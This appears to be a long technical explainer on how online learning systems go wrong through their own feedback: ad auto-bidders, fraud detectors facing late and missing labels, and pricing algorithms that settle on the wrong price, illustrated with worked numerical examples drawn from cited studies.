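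Real faults are often less obvious than a doubling. In *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions*, the consultant Rooijmans describes a client whose tracking overstated about 40% of conversions for three days, reporting them at roughly 135% of their real value. If those sales were of ordinary size, recorded revenue was about 14% too high, which could easily be mistaken for a few days of good sales.

Google offers data exclusions for such cases, which let an advertiser tell the auto-bidder to ignore a period of bad data. Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021) gives the example of a website that underreports its conversions for three days. The advertiser has to identify the problem and work out which dates to exclude. Choosing the dates is difficult because exclusions apply to clicks, not conversions, as Rooijmans points out in *Data exclusions don’t affect conversion reporting*.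 If the fault lasted from the 12th to the 14th of a month and customers often buy up to a week after clicking, the exclusion has to start around the 5th. The excluded conversions also stay in the advertiser's reports, which puzzled a member of Rooijmans's team.

Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* advises advertisers to apply an exclusion as soon as they find a problem, but to expect some fluctuation anyway. When the exclusion covers past dates, performance should begin to stabilise after a few days. So a fault that lasts three days can disturb bids for a week or more, even if someone notices it promptly. Data exclusions are unavailable for hotel and travel campaigns, according to Google's *About data exclusions*.

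The other manual correction is the seasonality adjustment, the forecast that advertisers can enter before a short sale. JumpFly's *Control Your Bids with Google Ads Data Exclusions and Seasonality Adjustments* (2021), an ad agency's guide, lists both tools under the advanced controls for bid strategies. Both depend on someone recognising when past data are wrong (exclusions) or about to become a poor guide (adjustments).

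### Why many bidders need not settle

Bids can be unstable even when the data are correct, because in a second-price auction one bidder's bid sets another bidder's price. When one controller adjusts its bids, it changes the conditions that the others respond to.

Paes Leme and colleagues study this in a model that leaves out every other source of trouble. Each auto-bidder knows exactly what every item is worth and how the auction will respond, and neither the items nor their values ever change. There are no budgets, only target returns. Each bidder multiplies all its values by one number, m. It raises m while it is getting more value than its target requires and lowers m when it is paying too much:

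dm/dt = value won − payments,

with the target already built into the values.

Suppose bidder 1 values two items at $2 and $1, and bidder 2 values them at $1 and $2. If both multipliers are 2, each bidder wins its preferred item and pays exactly $2, so neither adjusts. But if bidder 1's multiplier rises slightly, bidder 2 pays a little over $2 for its item and lowers its multiplier. This makes bidder 1's item cheaper, so bidder 1 has money to spare and raises its multiplier again. Eventually bidder 1 can win both items, worth $3 to it, for $3, while bidder 2 wins nothing. If bidder 2's multiplier had risen first, the outcome would have been the reverse. This market therefore has two stable states, and small differences at the start determine which bidder is shut out. The total value won is $3 in either state, compared with $4 when each bidder wins its preferred item.

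Paes Leme and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, bids settle when there are two bidders. With three bidders, they may not. In the paper's example, each bidder sets the price of the next bidder's favourite item, in a loop. When bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 pays more and cuts its bids. That lowers bidder 3's costs, so bidder 3 raises its bids. Bidder 1's favourite item then becomes more expensive, and bidder 1 cuts its bids. The bids continue in this cycle, which the simulations reached from different starting points. In larger rings, an even number of bidders produced two stable states and an odd number produced a cycle. When nine bidders formed three linked groups of three, the pattern never exactly repeated.

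The cycles would be hard to spot in an advertiser's report. As long as the multipliers stay within bounds, each bidder's average return approaches its target even if its bids never settle.

In a follow-up paper, *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) found that the bids can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting bids grows exponentially until long-term prediction becomes impossible. This can happen with only two bidders and two items. The result is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumes that the multipliers move continuously. Real software updates them in steps, and large enough steps can repeatedly overshoot the stable point. Smaller steps avoid this but make the software slower to respond to a real change. Anagnostides and colleagues also found chaos without discrete steps, but they had to design a market that imitates a well-known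 chaotic electronic circuit.

Both papers study constructed markets, and neither measures how often live ad auctions behave this way. A real auction has many more bidders, and its values drift, which might break up or hide a cycle. Still, the results show that a platform cannot assume its bidders will settle just because each follows a sensible rule.

### When pacing does converge

More reassuringly, Balseiro and Gur proved that bids converge when all bidders use their budget-pacing rule, and that in a large enough market no bidder gains much by switching to another strategy. But the convergence proof needs conditions that Gaitonde and colleagues call strong. Roughly, the effect of a bidder's multiplier on its own spending must outweigh the knock-on effects through everyone else's bids. In general, even computing a stable set of multipliers for second-price auctions is PPAD-hard, which means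 computer scientists know of no fast method and doubt that one exists.

The payment rule also affects stability. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder with a multiplier above 1 pays more than its items are worth and has to lower the multiplier. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that in their model, all multipliers in a first-price auction converge to 1 in any market. In one simulated market, oscillation stopped once the price gave about 15% weight to the winner's own bid and the rest to the second-highest bid. They caution that scaling all bids by one number may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction, so bidders using a better strategy might behave differently.

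Gaitonde and colleagues study how much value can be lost if the bids never converge. They measure liquid welfare, the most that advertisers would pay for the ads they received, with each advertiser's amount capped at its budget. If all bidders use gradient-based pacing, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best achievable, minus a term that becomes negligible over a long campaign. The guarantee covers first-price and second-price auctions as well as the multi-slot auctions common in search. It still allows about half of the achievable welfare to be lost, and because it applies to the market as a whole, it does not protect a particular advertiser from being shut out.

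For an individual advertiser in a stable market, adaptive pacing also has vanishing regret compared with the best fixed multiplier. No algorithm can guarantee this if conditions can change arbitrarily, because whether to spend now or save depends on auctions that have not happened yet. Gaitonde and colleagues also simulated competing learners with data from Microsoft's Bing. Adam, a popular alternative update rule, reduced bidders' regret, so individual advertisers would prefer it, but it also lowered liquid welfare across the market.

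### Learning bidders in first-price and second-price auctions

Some research replaces pacing with bidders that learn from scratch which bids pay off. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders who each value the item at 1 and can bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Both use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-term payoff from each bid b. After bidding b and earning r, the program updates

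Q(b) ← (1 − α) Q(b) + α [r + γ max Q],

where α is the learning rate, γ is the weight on future payoffs, and max Q is the highest current estimate. The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

Across 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the second-price bidders converged to 0.95, the competitive outcome, while the first-price bidders ended up paying only 0.24 on average.

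The explanation is that first-price bidders return to lower bids after bidding each other up. Suppose both bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, experiments and eventually also reaches 0.35, so each now averages only 0.325. But Q-learning updates only the estimate for the bid it has just made, so the estimate for 0.30 still reflects the time when both were bidding it. Both programs therefore drift back to 0.30. In a second-price auction, a winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, so bids don't fall back in this way.

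The low bids persisted when Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the rate of random bids constant for 100 million auctions. They disappeared when each bidder received the lowest bid that would have won. The programs could then update their estimates for all bids at once (full feedback) instead of only for the bid they had made (bandit feedback), and the updates showed that a bid of 0.30 would have lost. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-ad exchange to first-price auctions.

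*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment, however, and found that the low bids depend on the learners' initial Q-values. Banchio and Skrzypacz had set these values above any payoff the bidders could achieve, to encourage early exploration.

The more serious difficulty is that the dominant bidding systems on exchanges pace budgets instead of running Q-learning, as Rawat (2023) points out in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*. In the paper's simulations, which varied many factors at once, the auction format had a negligible effect on revenue when the bidders were Q-learners with constant values. First-price auctions earned less than second-price auctions when the bidders were contextual bandits, which use information about each auction to choose a bid, but more when the bidders paced their budgets. The number of bidders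 mattered more than the settings of the learning algorithms.

This makes it unsafe to choose an auction format for a real exchange based on the Q-learning result. It also makes collusion harder to detect, because budget-paced bidders may bid well below their values to make their money last, and this can look the same as learned coordination in outcome data. Rawat's evidence also comes from simulations, because most data on real auctions are proprietary. None of these experiments includes a seller that adapts its rules to exploit the learners.

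### Exploring without emptying the budget

More ambitious auto-bidders use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a whole bidding strategy by trial and error. The trials cost the advertiser money. *HOBA* (2026) warns that unconstrained exploration can exhaust a budget or break a cost target within minutes, and *DRIVE* (2026) calls online reinforcement learning generally impractical for live bidding.

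*No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (2025) describes a theoretical method for a bidder that learns only whether it won. The algorithm divides the range of possible bids into a grid, tries each bid a fixed number of times, and uses the results to bid conservatively. With 20 grid points and 100 trials of each, the bidder would make its first 2,000 bids to gather information, and many of them would be far too high. The average loss approaches zero over a long enough campaign, but a small advertiser's budget might run out first.

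Companies therefore mostly train on logs of past auctions, which is called offline reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) explains that a strategy still in training is not allowed to interact with the live ad system. Only separate exploration strategies that engineers consider safe may collect new data. Many industrial systems do not use even these and stay offline. Their strategies may improve with each new release, but they do not learn online in the sense used here, even if a pacing controller adjusts the bids throughout the day.

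Offline training avoids the cost of exploration, but *HOBA* reports that strategies trained this way often fail to generalise when the live market differs from the recorded one. Its own method trains a pool of different bidding strategies offline and lets the online learner choose only among them. The learner can switch strategies when the market changes, but it cannot try a bid that none of them would make. Its safety depends on the pool, because all the strategies learned from past auctions and could all bid badly in a market unlike any in the logs.

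## How does a fraud detector learn when labels are late and missing?

A fraud detector may have to wait a month for the label that shows whether a payment was fraudulent, and if it blocks the payment, the label may never arrive. Researchers use the term "verification latency" for the delay between a decision and the arrival of its true label. A budget-pacing bidder can update as soon as an auction closes because the price it paid is available then.

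### From payment to label

Suppose someone buys headphones online for €180. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe the checks that follow, based on the system their industrial partner used every day. The card issuer's server first confirms that the card is active and has enough money behind it. Blocking rules then refuse payments that look obviously fraudulent. Investigators write these rules by hand and keep them secret, but the paper gives an invented example that denies internet payments to unsecured websites. The rules have to work almost instantly, so they use only the payment request, not the cardholder's history.

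If the payment passes, the issuer authorises it. The system compares the purchase with the cardholder's past spending only after authorisation. A second set of handwritten rules and a statistical model each give the payment a fraud score. An example rule assigns a score of 0.95 if the card's previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour earlier.

The detector raises alerts for the riskiest payments, and investigators phone the cardholders. If a cardholder did not make the payment, the investigator labels it fraudulent, blocks the card and checks its other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels.

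Investigators never see most payments, so an unreviewed fraudulent payment is labelled as fraud only if the cardholder disputes it, perhaps weeks later. The bank can then reverse the payment (a chargeback). If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the system records it as genuine.

| What happens to the payment | Label | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or model blocks it | None | Never |
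| An investigator checks the card | Fraudulent or genuine, after a call to the cardholder | Usually within a day |
| The cardholder disputes it | Fraudulent | Days or weeks later |
| Nobody disputes it | Genuine by default | After a fixed wait, such as a month |

The default label can be wrong, because a fraud that no one notices enters the training data as an honest payment.

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the model only raises alerts about payments that have already gone through, and handwritten rules do the blocking. At Stripe, the model's score can block a payment, so the model removes some of its own future training examples. Investigators in the Dal Pozzolo system send in labels all day, but the model usually retrains once, in the evening, when enough labels have accumulated, so it is not strictly an online learner.

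### One hundred alerts a day

Investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and they may start ignoring alerts if too many are false. So the most useful measure is alert precision, the share of alerts that are real frauds.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study by the same team, replayed two sets of European card payments under these conditions. The larger set held 21.8 million payments from 136 days in 2013 and early 2014, or about 160,000 a day, of which about 304 were fraudulent. Each day, simulated investigators checked the 100 payments the model ranked as riskiest and returned their labels. The labels for all other payments arrived after seven days.

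The usual approach would pool every available label and train one model. But the pool contained only 700 investigated payments, from the last seven days, against roughly 2.5 million with delayed labels, so the investigators' work had almost no influence. The team therefore trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, and averaged their predictions:

p = α p_F + (1 − α) p_D, with α = 0.5.

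p_F is the fraud probability from the model trained on feedback, and p_D is the probability from the model trained on delayed labels. A payment that scores 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other averages 0.6, so it ranks below a payment that scores 0.8 and 0.7, which averages 0.75. Because the list has only 100 places, the alerts are mostly for payments that score high on both models.

| Trained on | Alert precision, 2013 data | Alert precision, 2014 data |
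|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| All labels pooled in one model | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Two separate models, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

On the 2013 data, separate training replaced about 13 false alarms in every 100 alerts with real frauds. A detector trained on only 700 recent labels did better than one trained on millions of older ones.

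A model learns different things from the two kinds of label. Investigators saw only payments that the previous day's model had ranked as risky, and more than half of these were frauds, compared with about 0.2% of all payments. A model trained on these cases learns to separate frauds from honest payments that look like frauds, which is what matters at the top of the ranking. But it judges ordinary payments poorly, and in the 2017 study such a model had by far the lowest AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks all payments.

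The extra weight that separate training gives to the investigators' labels may matter more than the separation itself. The 2015 study also tested an ensemble of 17 models, 16 trained on one day of delayed labels each and one on the investigators' feedback. Raising the feedback model's share of the vote from one seventeenth to one half increased precision on the 2013 data from 55.5% to 68.3%. A single model that counted each investigated payment many times might achieve a similar gain, but the team did not report that test.

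The 2017 study extended the work to more than 75 million payments. When the team joined months from different parts of the year to create sudden drift, the precision of the combined model fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for the model that used only delayed labels. Choosing the best weight in hindsight each day barely improved precision over equal weighting, and the chosen weights averaged 0.52. More feedback helped, whether it came from a longer history or from checking more cards per day. The team suggests that companies could use such tests to decide whether hiring more investigators would be worth the cost.

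The detector still misses most fraud. There are 304 frauds a day and 100 alerts, so even perfect alerts would cover only a third of the frauds. At 69.7% precision, the alerts miss more than 230 frauds a day. Cardholders have to discover these themselves unless investigators find them while checking a card's other payments.

### Why reweighting failed

The investigators' labels are a biased sample, and statisticians have a standard correction for that. They give each example the weight

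w = P(selected) / P(selected | this payment),

so that cases unlikely to enter the sample count for more. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this in 2017 and it made the alerts less precise.

If investigators check one payment in 1,000, a payment with a 50% chance of selection gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, while one with a 1% chance gets 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, fifty times as much. But the payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gives the least weight to the cases that investigators need the model to recognise. The correction did work when the team picked the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

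A fraud detector could also send investigators a few payments to check solely to obtain labels for training. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic because each check would replace one on a more suspicious payment, and investigators would ignore the requests.

### The payments that never get a label

Late labels at least arrive. Blocked payments never get one, and this selective-labels problem can keep a false alarm alive indefinitely.

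A model might learn from one bad week that orders shipped to a university town are risky, and start to block all of them. No honest orders from the town can then enter the training data. If the model retrains on only the last 15 days, the data will contain no orders from the town after 15 days of blocking, so retraining can't correct the mistake. The company's reports may even look good, because fraud from the town has fallen to zero.

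### Releasing a random share

To get the missing labels, the company can explore by letting through a random share of the payments it would otherwise block and waiting to learn which are fraudulent. Suppose the model marks 10,000 payments for blocking and the company releases 5% of them, or 500. If 150 of those prove fraudulent, the fraud rate is 30%, and the best estimate for all 10,000 is 3,000 fraudulent payments and 7,000 legitimate ones.

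With 500 releases, the estimated number of honest customers has a 95% range of about 6,600 to 7,400 due to chance alone. The labels also arrive late, so the company has to wait until the dispute period ends before it trusts the count. Any fraud that no cardholder reports will make the model look worse than it is.

The released payments can also train the next model. Each one represents 20 marked payments, so it gets a weight of 20, as Google gives extra weight to the non-clicks it keeps. This weighting avoids the problem Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had, because the company sets the probability of release itself and every marked payment has some chance of being released.

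A company can use the same sample to judge a new model before deployment. Suppose the new model would approve 200 of the 500 released payments, and 20 of those were fraudulent. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate that the new model would let through 400 more frauds than the current model but also serve 3,600 more honest customers. Without the releases, the company would have no labels for these payments. Estimating what would have happened under a different decision is called counterfactual evaluation. Michael Manapat, a manager at Stripe, gave a public talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, on how the company evaluates and trains its fraud models.

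Releasing suspicious payments to learn from them lets some real fraud through. If the average fraud is worth $100, the 150 released frauds cost $15,000. A company can reduce this loss by releasing borderline payments more often than very suspicious ones, say 10% against 1%, and counting each released payment as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second. But then a single fraud among the very suspicious payments changes the estimate by 100 payments. Capping the amount of any released payment also limits the loss, but the company then learns nothing about large purchases.

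The harder problem is that the experiment can harm merchants and cardholders, neither of whom has agreed to it. Where the merchant bears the chargeback, the payment company gains information at the merchant's expense. The cardholder may get a refund but still has to notice the charge, dispute it and perhaps wait for a new card. The company knows in advance that about three in ten of the payments it releases for the experiment will be fraudulent.

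On the other side, 7,000 customers were wrongly refused. They never agreed to anything either, and without the test nobody would count them. The practice is easiest to defend when the company running the test tells merchants about it and covers the losses itself.

### Does updating after every label help?

When labels are this slow and scarce, a fraud model may not gain anything from updating as soon as each one arrives. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 6.5 million records of bank customers adding a new payee account. The model had to predict whether the account would receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days, which happened in fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

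Online learning seems well suited to the task. Most of the fraudulent accounts are discovered within days, while accounts count as genuine only after 30 days. An online learner can therefore use September's frauds as they are discovered, whereas a model that retrains on complete months can't use them until early November.

Amekoe and colleagues compared Adaptive Random Forest with XGBoost. Adaptive Random Forest is a leading online method that grows a collection of decision trees as labels arrive. XGBoost is a batch method in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision of the alerts as the alert threshold drops to catch more frauds. Random guessing would score below 0.1%.

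| Model | When it learns | Average score, January to August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | After each label | 14.2% |
| XGBoost | Monthly, from the latest month | 19.2% |
| XGBoost | Never after the start | 19.9% |
| XGBoost | Monthly, from the latest three months | 23.4% |

The online model performed worse than a model that was never updated. Monthly retraining on new data also did no better than never updating, apparently because frauds are so rare. A month of about 540,000 records contains at most about 540 frauds, and the model that was never updated had been trained on three months of them.

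Drift still hurt performance. From April to August, the frozen model averaged 17.4%, against 22.4% for the model that retrained on three months of data. But the frozen model had the best score of all in March, which suggests that an old fraud pattern had come back. Retraining helped as long as the model also kept enough of the older frauds.

The online and batch models used different algorithms as well as different schedules, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The study also trained one neural network, TabSRA, in different ways, which allows a cleaner comparison. TabSRA scored 15.7% when retrained each month on the latest month alone, 18.3% when it kept its weights and adjusted them with each month's data, and 18.9% when retrained on three months. Keeping the weights therefore worked nearly as well as retraining on older data, which is consistent with the results from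 Bing's ad models. The study is thus stronger evidence against the particular online tree methods it tested than against continual learning in general.

Yelleti (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion in *ROSFD*. The proposed system trains offline, then updates only when a statistical test detects drift. On a card-fraud dataset, updates triggered by the best of three tests raised Adaptive Random Forest's score from 0.737 to 0.769.

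This is weak evidence for a live fraud system. The experiments don't account for label delay, and the paper splits the data at random before streaming them, which would mix early payments with late ones and obscure any real drift. Only one of the five datasets concerns card fraud. On that dataset, a simpler tree model scored 0.763 with or without drift detection, and another scored worse with it.

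The score also overstates how useful the model would be. Yelleti calls it AUC but computes it by averaging the share of frauds the model catches, 68.8%, and the share of legitimate payments it doesn't flag, 84.9%. At the dataset's stated fraud rate of 0.06%, a million payments would include 600 frauds. The model would catch about 413 of them but also flag some 151,000 legitimate payments. That is about 365 false alarms for each fraud caught, too many for a team limited to 100 alerts a day.

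Amekoe and colleagues also found that drift detection can make a fraud detector worse when frauds are rare. Adding it to one online tree model cut the score from 8.8% to 2.0%. They suggest that drift tests respond mainly to errors on honest cases, so the model may discard the branches that recognise an uncommon fraud.

Adaptive methods do better in some related fields. *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (2025), a study of network traffic, found that a batch-trained random forest performed poorly after drift, while an adaptive forest recovered. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026), a broader benchmark, found that the methods it classes as "streaming" lost less accuracy under drift than another group of methods, but were still less accurate overall. For fraud with delayed labels, the best-supported choice is regular batch retraining on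 several months of data, with extra weight on the cases investigators have just confirmed.

### Retraining when the experts disagree

A company can also use investigators' reactions to decide when to retrain. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOCK*, describe such a system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. SHERLOCK is a language model that helps investigators review suspicious cases, rather than scoring payments at checkout. It reads a case, lists the risks and proposes a verdict, which an expert accepts or corrects.

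The model relies on a store of company knowledge that began with 1,850 entries, including definitions, past cases and innocent explanations for odd behaviour. It drafts an analysis, looks up entries relevant to the risks in the draft, then revises it. When a new fraud tactic appears, staff can add an entry that takes effect almost immediately, without changing the model's weights. The experts' corrections also become examples for later fine-tuning.

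The system needs people to supply the labels, but it starts each round of batch retraining automatically. A round begins when the share of analyses that experts accept, averaged over seven days, drops 5% below the stable level reached after the last update. From 86%, this would mean a fall to about 82%. Over 90 days, the acceptance rate declined and recovered twice. After the first retraining, triggered around day 32, it climbed for about a week and settled at 86%. After the second, it reached 87%.

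The record is encouraging but short, and it comes from JD.com, which built the system. The company did not report running an older version alongside the retrained one, so new knowledge entries or a change in the fraudsters' behaviour, rather than the retraining, may explain part of each recovery.

An expert's acceptance also doesn't confirm fraud. In a live comparison, the average review time fell from 15.2 minutes to 3.1, and experts accepted 82% of the explanations, against 31% of the older system's. An expert who spends three minutes on a well-argued case may approve a mistake that a fifteen-minute review would have exposed. If experts became too trusting, the acceptance rate would stay high and retraining would never start. The reported rise from 945 to 4,600 cases a day adds little independent evidence, because both figures amount to about 240 hours of review a day and the rise follows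 from the shorter review time.

### Honest customers who get refused

A false decline is an honest payment that a fraud system refuses. Stripe says Radar wrongly declines 0.1% of legitimate payments, but even at that rate, false declines can make up a large share of the payments a system blocks. The 7,000 honest customers in the example above would be 0.1% of seven million legitimate payments but 70% of everyone the system blocked. At Stripe's estimated fraud rate, about half of the payments Radar blocked would be honest even if it stopped every fraud. The 0.1% is Stripe's own figure, and any such figure has to be an estimate because of selective labels.

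A shop may have little reason to fix the problem even when it knows the numbers. If each fraud costs $100, each honest sale earns $10, and 3,000 of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent, blocking them all saves $300,000 and gives up $70,000 in profit. The shop comes out $230,000 ahead, even though it blocks more than two honest payments for every fraudulent one.

Catching more fraud can mean more false accusations. In a test of 1,000 cases, the main version of Lu and colleagues' SHERLOCK caught 84% of malicious cases but wrongly classed 10% of benign cases as malicious. JD.com's older system caught 82% and wrongly classed 4%. An expert reviews SHERLOCK's verdicts, which gives customers some protection that an automatic block at checkout does not.

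In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a blocking rule refuses one payment but leaves the card active, so the customer can try again elsewhere. When investigators confirm a fraud, they block the card immediately, which stops the thief but leaves the victim without a working card. Even a false alert that blocks nothing leads to a phone call to an honest cardholder, and in the 2015 study, 30 to 34 of every 100 alerts were false.

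None of these studies breaks the errors down by income, nationality or age, so they cannot show whether the errors affect some groups more than others. But Lu and colleagues give examples of honest behaviour that a language model lacking company knowledge misread as fraud. It attributed 20 restaurant deliveries ordered from the same internet address to bots, though students on a campus or colleagues in an office often share an address. It treated 80 orders sent to several provinces as a sign of scalping, though a company buying supplies or gifts could produce the same pattern. It also mistook bulk purchases on JD.com's auction site for speculation in rare collectibles, though the site mostly sells cheap second-hand and clearance goods.

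## How does a pricing algorithm learn demand, and why can it settle on the wrong price?

A seller sees only its sales at the prices it sets, just as a fraud detector gets no outcome data for the payments it blocks. To choose a price, the seller has to estimate its sales at other prices with a model of demand.

The simplest model is a straight line. At price p, the seller sells an average of

d(p) = a − bp

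units a day, with random noise on top. Here a is the number of units it could give away for nothing, and b is the number of sales it loses for each dollar it adds to the price. If the goods cost nothing to supply, the seller wants the highest revenue, p(a − bp), which it gets at p = a/(2b).

The seller doesn't know a or b. An obvious approach is to fit a line to all past prices and sales, charge the price that would be best if the line were correct, and refit the line as new sales come in. This is online learning with only two parameters. Researchers call it greedy or myopic pricing, because the seller chooses each price only to maximize immediate revenue. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, cite a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report that found that the practice was common in many industries and that executives usually did not experiment with prices.

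### A price that confirms itself

Suppose true demand is 100 − 2p units a day at a price of p dollars. The best price is $25, which sells 50 units and brings in $1,250 a day. The seller starts by charging $30 for one week and $40 for the next. On average it would sell 280 units and then 140, but by chance it sells 240 and 180. The line through these results, in daily sales, is 60 − 0.857p, and its best price is 60/(2 × 0.857) = $35.

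| Price | True average sales | Sales on the seller's line | True revenue | Revenue on the seller's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 50 | 38.6 | $1,250 | $964 |
| $30 | 40 | 34.3 | $1,200 | $1,029 |
| $35 | 30 | 30 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| $40 | 20 | 25.7 | $800 | $1,029 |

The seller's demand line is wrong at every price in the table except $35, which the seller now charges. At that price, the seller expects to sell 30 units a day and does, so its forecasts look excellent. But it earns $200 a day less than it would at the best price, or $73,000 a year.

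More sales data at $35 do not correct the error. The fitted slope depends on how sales differ between high and low prices, and $35 is the average of the prices so far, so sales at $35 have no effect on the slope. After a thousand days, the slope still depends only on the two unlucky weeks at the start. In practice, noise would shift the line and the price a little, but these shifts get smaller as data accumulate.

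The seller could also have stalled at other prices. For any price p, the line with a = 2(100 − 2p) and b = (100 − 2p)/p predicts the correct sales at p and makes p the best price. At $30, that line is 80 − 1.33p. It matches the true line only at $25.

Researchers call this failure incomplete learning. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) shows that a greedy seller may never find the best price. Keskin and Zeevi describe an earlier result for a seller who knows that one of two demand curves must be correct. Under mild conditions, greedy pricing ends up either at the best price or at the one price where both curves predict the same sales, each with positive probability. If the two lines in the table were the only candidates, that uninformative price would be $35.

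### Varying the price on purpose

The solution is exploration, and den Boer and Zwart propose a simple form of it. Their seller calculates the greedy price as before, but if that price falls inside a "taboo interval" around the average of all past prices, the seller must charge a price outside the interval instead.

If the interval extends $2 on either side of $35, the seller might charge $33. The false line predicts 31.7 sales a day, but true demand is 34. Over many days, the extra sales make the fitted slope steeper, which lowers the greedy price. Once the greedy price is well away from the average of past prices, the rule no longer changes it, because prices already vary enough to be informative.

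The interval shrinks over time, and small deviations from the best price cost little because the lost revenue grows with the square of the error. In the example, charging p instead of $25 costs 2(p − 25)² dollars a day, so a $10 error costs $200 but a $1 error costs only $2. Suppose the seller knew the best price but still deviated from it by 5/t^(1/4) dollars on day t. The deviation would be $5 on the first day and 50 cents on the 10,000th. Over all 10,000 days this would cost about $10,000, while staying at $35 would cost $2 million.

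That cost grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of periods. If the deviations shrink much faster, the seller learns too slowly, and if they shrink more slowly, it loses too much revenue to experimentation. Den Boer and Zwart prove that their method's regret, the revenue lost compared with always charging the best price, grows no faster than T^(1/2+δ) for any positive δ. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a seller who starts with no knowledge of the demand line can't do better than order √T in the worst case, and that suitable modifications of greedy pricing achieve this rate.

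A seller that already knows its average sales at one price can do much better, with regret of order log T rather than √T. Keskin and Zeevi give the example of a bank that has charged the same interest rate on a loan for years. It knows how many customers accept that rate but not how many would accept another. When the number of loan offers rises from 10,000 to 40,000, √T doubles but log T grows by only 15%. The bank does better because it has only the slope of its demand line left to learn, and any rate other than the old one gives information about it. But the bank still has to try other rates to learn that slope. Knowing that $35 sells exactly 30 units would not help the seller above, because both demand lines pass through that point.

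A seller with several products has to vary their prices in different directions. If a shop always raises the prices of coffee and tea together, it can't separate the effect of the coffee price on coffee sales from the effect of the tea price, which can make customers switch between the two. Keskin and Zeevi propose orthogonal pricing, which spreads price changes across all the independent directions.

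These guarantees assume a fixed demand curve and, in den Boer and Zwart's model, a single seller with enough stock to serve everyone. Concept drift breaks the first assumption. A seller whose price experiments have shrunk to a few cents would take a long time to notice that customers had become more sensitive to price. In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi (2015) derive near-optimal policies for changing demand, but how well these can perform depends on how much the demand curve changes over the selling period.

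### When the model leaves something out

Varying prices helps the seller above because the true demand curve is a line its model can fit. If the model can't represent how customers behave, more data may only confirm the mistake. Airlines face a version of this problem when they decide how many seats to hold back for passengers who will pay a high fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes how wrong assumptions about customers can make high-fare sales and revenue fall systematically over time.

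Suppose a flight has 100 seats and two fares, $300 and $100. Eighty business travellers would pay $300 if they had to, and 40 tourists would pay only $100. They book in random order, and everyone takes the cheap fare while it lasts. The airline reserves 70 seats for the high fare and sells the other 30 cheaply. On average, 20 of those 30 go to business travellers, and the remaining 60 business travellers pay $300. The airline concludes that high-fare demand is 60 and reserves 60 seats on the next flight.

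| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $100 | Sold at $300 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 60 | $21,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 53 | $19,900 |
| 3 | 53 | 47 | 49 | $19,400 |
| 4 | 49 | 51 | 46 | $18,900 |
| Eventually | about 40 | about 60 | about 40 | about $18,000 |

Each time the airline cuts the number of protected seats, more business travellers buy cheap tickets, and the airline mistakes the lost full-fare sales for weak demand. With about 40 seats protected, the forecast finally matches the sales, as it did for the seller at $35. The airline would have earned $24,000 if it had offered no cheap seats.

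Cooper and colleagues explain that the airline goes wrong because it ignores how cheap tickets affect high-fare sales. Better estimates of "high-fare demand" would not help, because it is not a fixed number. The airline needs a model in which demand for one fare depends on whether the other is available. The spiral can also occur without continual updates, since an analyst who revised the forecast by hand after every flight would produce the same one.

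The same three researchers have also studied pricing models that leave out competitors. Suppose, for example, that each of two sellers has demand 100 − 3p + q, where p is its own price and q is the other's. If both prices always move together, each seller's records fit 100 − 2p, and each settles on $25. But with the competitor at $25, a seller's demand is 125 − 3p, so it would earn more at $20.83. If both sellers understood this and kept responding to each other, they would end up at $20. Their shared error therefore produces a supracompetitive price (one above the competitive level) without any agreement. If they varied their prices independently, each could learn the correct slope of 3.

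### Price experiments on grocery shoppers

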